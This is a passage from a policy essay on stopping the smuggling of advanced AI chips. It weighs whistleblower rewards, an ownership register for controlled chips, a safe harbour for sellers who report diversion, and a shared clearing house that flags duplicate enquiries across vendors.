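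Companies object that rewards tempt employees to bypass the compliance department, and that a company may lose its credit for self-disclosure if an employee reports to BIS first. The SEC addresses the first problem by letting employees who report internally keep their place in line for an award if they go to the SEC within 120 days. A bill on chips could copy this rule. The second problem is partly an advantage, because a company that knows its employees may report it has a reason to disclose quickly.

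A more serious flaw is that the reward depends on a fine. An employee who gets a suspicious order stopped before anything ships may earn nothing, because there may be no violation to punish, while one who waits until $50 million worth of servers has left could receive a large reward. Small smuggling firms may also be unable to pay a fine, and foreign ones may refuse to. A fixed payment for information that stops a shipment would cost the government less than a share of a large fine and would give employees a reason to report earlier.

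BIS can already refer some informants to the Treasury, whose reward programme for money laundering and sanctions cases covers certain export violations. But a worker who packs servers is unlikely to know that a tip about chips might qualify for a reward under a banking law.

### A register of owners

Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald proposed a register of advanced chips in a 2023 working paper for the Center for a New American Security. The register would list each controlled chip and its owner, and the owner would have to record any resale. Inspectors could then pick chips at random from the register and ask to see them.

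The register would add together purchases from different vendors, which no single company can do. In the earlier data-centre example, it would combine the two orders of 5,000 chips if they went to different vendors. It might also have drawn attention to Megaspeed's purchases sooner, though Commerce found that company even without a register.

Companies would worry about confidentiality, because the register would reveal who is building how much computing power and where. BIS would have to protect it like any other trade secret. Smugglers could also enter false owners, but they would have to keep the lie consistent for years, through inspections and repairs, whereas a false shipping form only has to hold up until the goods leave port.

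The DEA had a complete register of opioid sales and still missed what it showed. A chip register should be easier to analyse because it would be much smaller and the items far more valuable, but someone would still have to be responsible for looking at it every week.

### Protecting the company that tells

None of this removes a seller's fear that a report will lead BIS to the seller's own earlier sales. A safe harbour, meaning a promise not to penalise a company that follows certain steps, could reduce that fear.

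BIS (2004) proposed a safe harbour tied to its list of red flags. The proposal would have deleted the sentence saying that BIS's guidance "does not change or interpret" the regulations. That sentence remains, and sellers still have no guarantee that dealing properly with every red flag will protect them.

A promise to protect companies that report diversion is hard to draft. Companies will not trust one that is too narrow, but one that is too broad would let a vendor sell to a smuggler for two years, report the smuggler the week before investigators arrive, and keep the profit. A sensible version would protect a company from lawsuits by the customer it reports and from penalties for honest mistakes about that customer, but not from penalties for sales it knowingly made to a smuggler. American banks already have the protection from lawsuits. Congress could give it to chip sellers without deciding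 anything about penalties. Probably only customers who had been wrongly reported would object, and they would need some way to clear their names with BIS.

Protecting companies that report would probably do more than a legal duty to encourage reports about established customers, because the obstacle there is the harm a company could suffer by reporting. Protection would not help if the company hasn't noticed anything suspicious.

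### A shared clearing house

A clearing house would compare enquiries across rival companies, as the pump manufacturer's database did across its sales offices. Each vendor and distributor would send in the names, addresses, telephone numbers and shopping lists from its larger enquiries. If the same list arrived from two different buyers, or one buyer had written to six sellers, the clearing house would tell the sellers concerned.

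A vendor can currently spot a duplicate inquiry only if the buyer carelessly writes to the same vendor twice. Opioid distributors can now get information about a buyer's dealings with other distributors, through both the DEA's data and the clearing house in their settlement.

Rivals that exchange customer lists may break competition law, so an independent body would have to run the system, leave out prices and reveal only that a match exists. Distributors would resist even this, because their customers' names are among their most valuable assets. The system would also produce false matches. AI companies often ask several vendors for quotes on the same servers, and two resellers may be bidding to supply the same university. The share of honest enquiries that produce a match would almost certainly be higher than the 1% in the screening example, which would make a match weaker evidence. At 10%,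 a match would multiply the odds that an enquiry is illicit by only 5, instead of 50.

A fairly cheap trial would settle that number. Nvidia, Dell, Supermicro and Hewlett Packard Enterprise could give an independent body a year of old enquiries, and BIS could mark those it now knows came from smugglers. If the smugglers had written to no more sellers than honest buyers do, nobody would need to build the clearing house.
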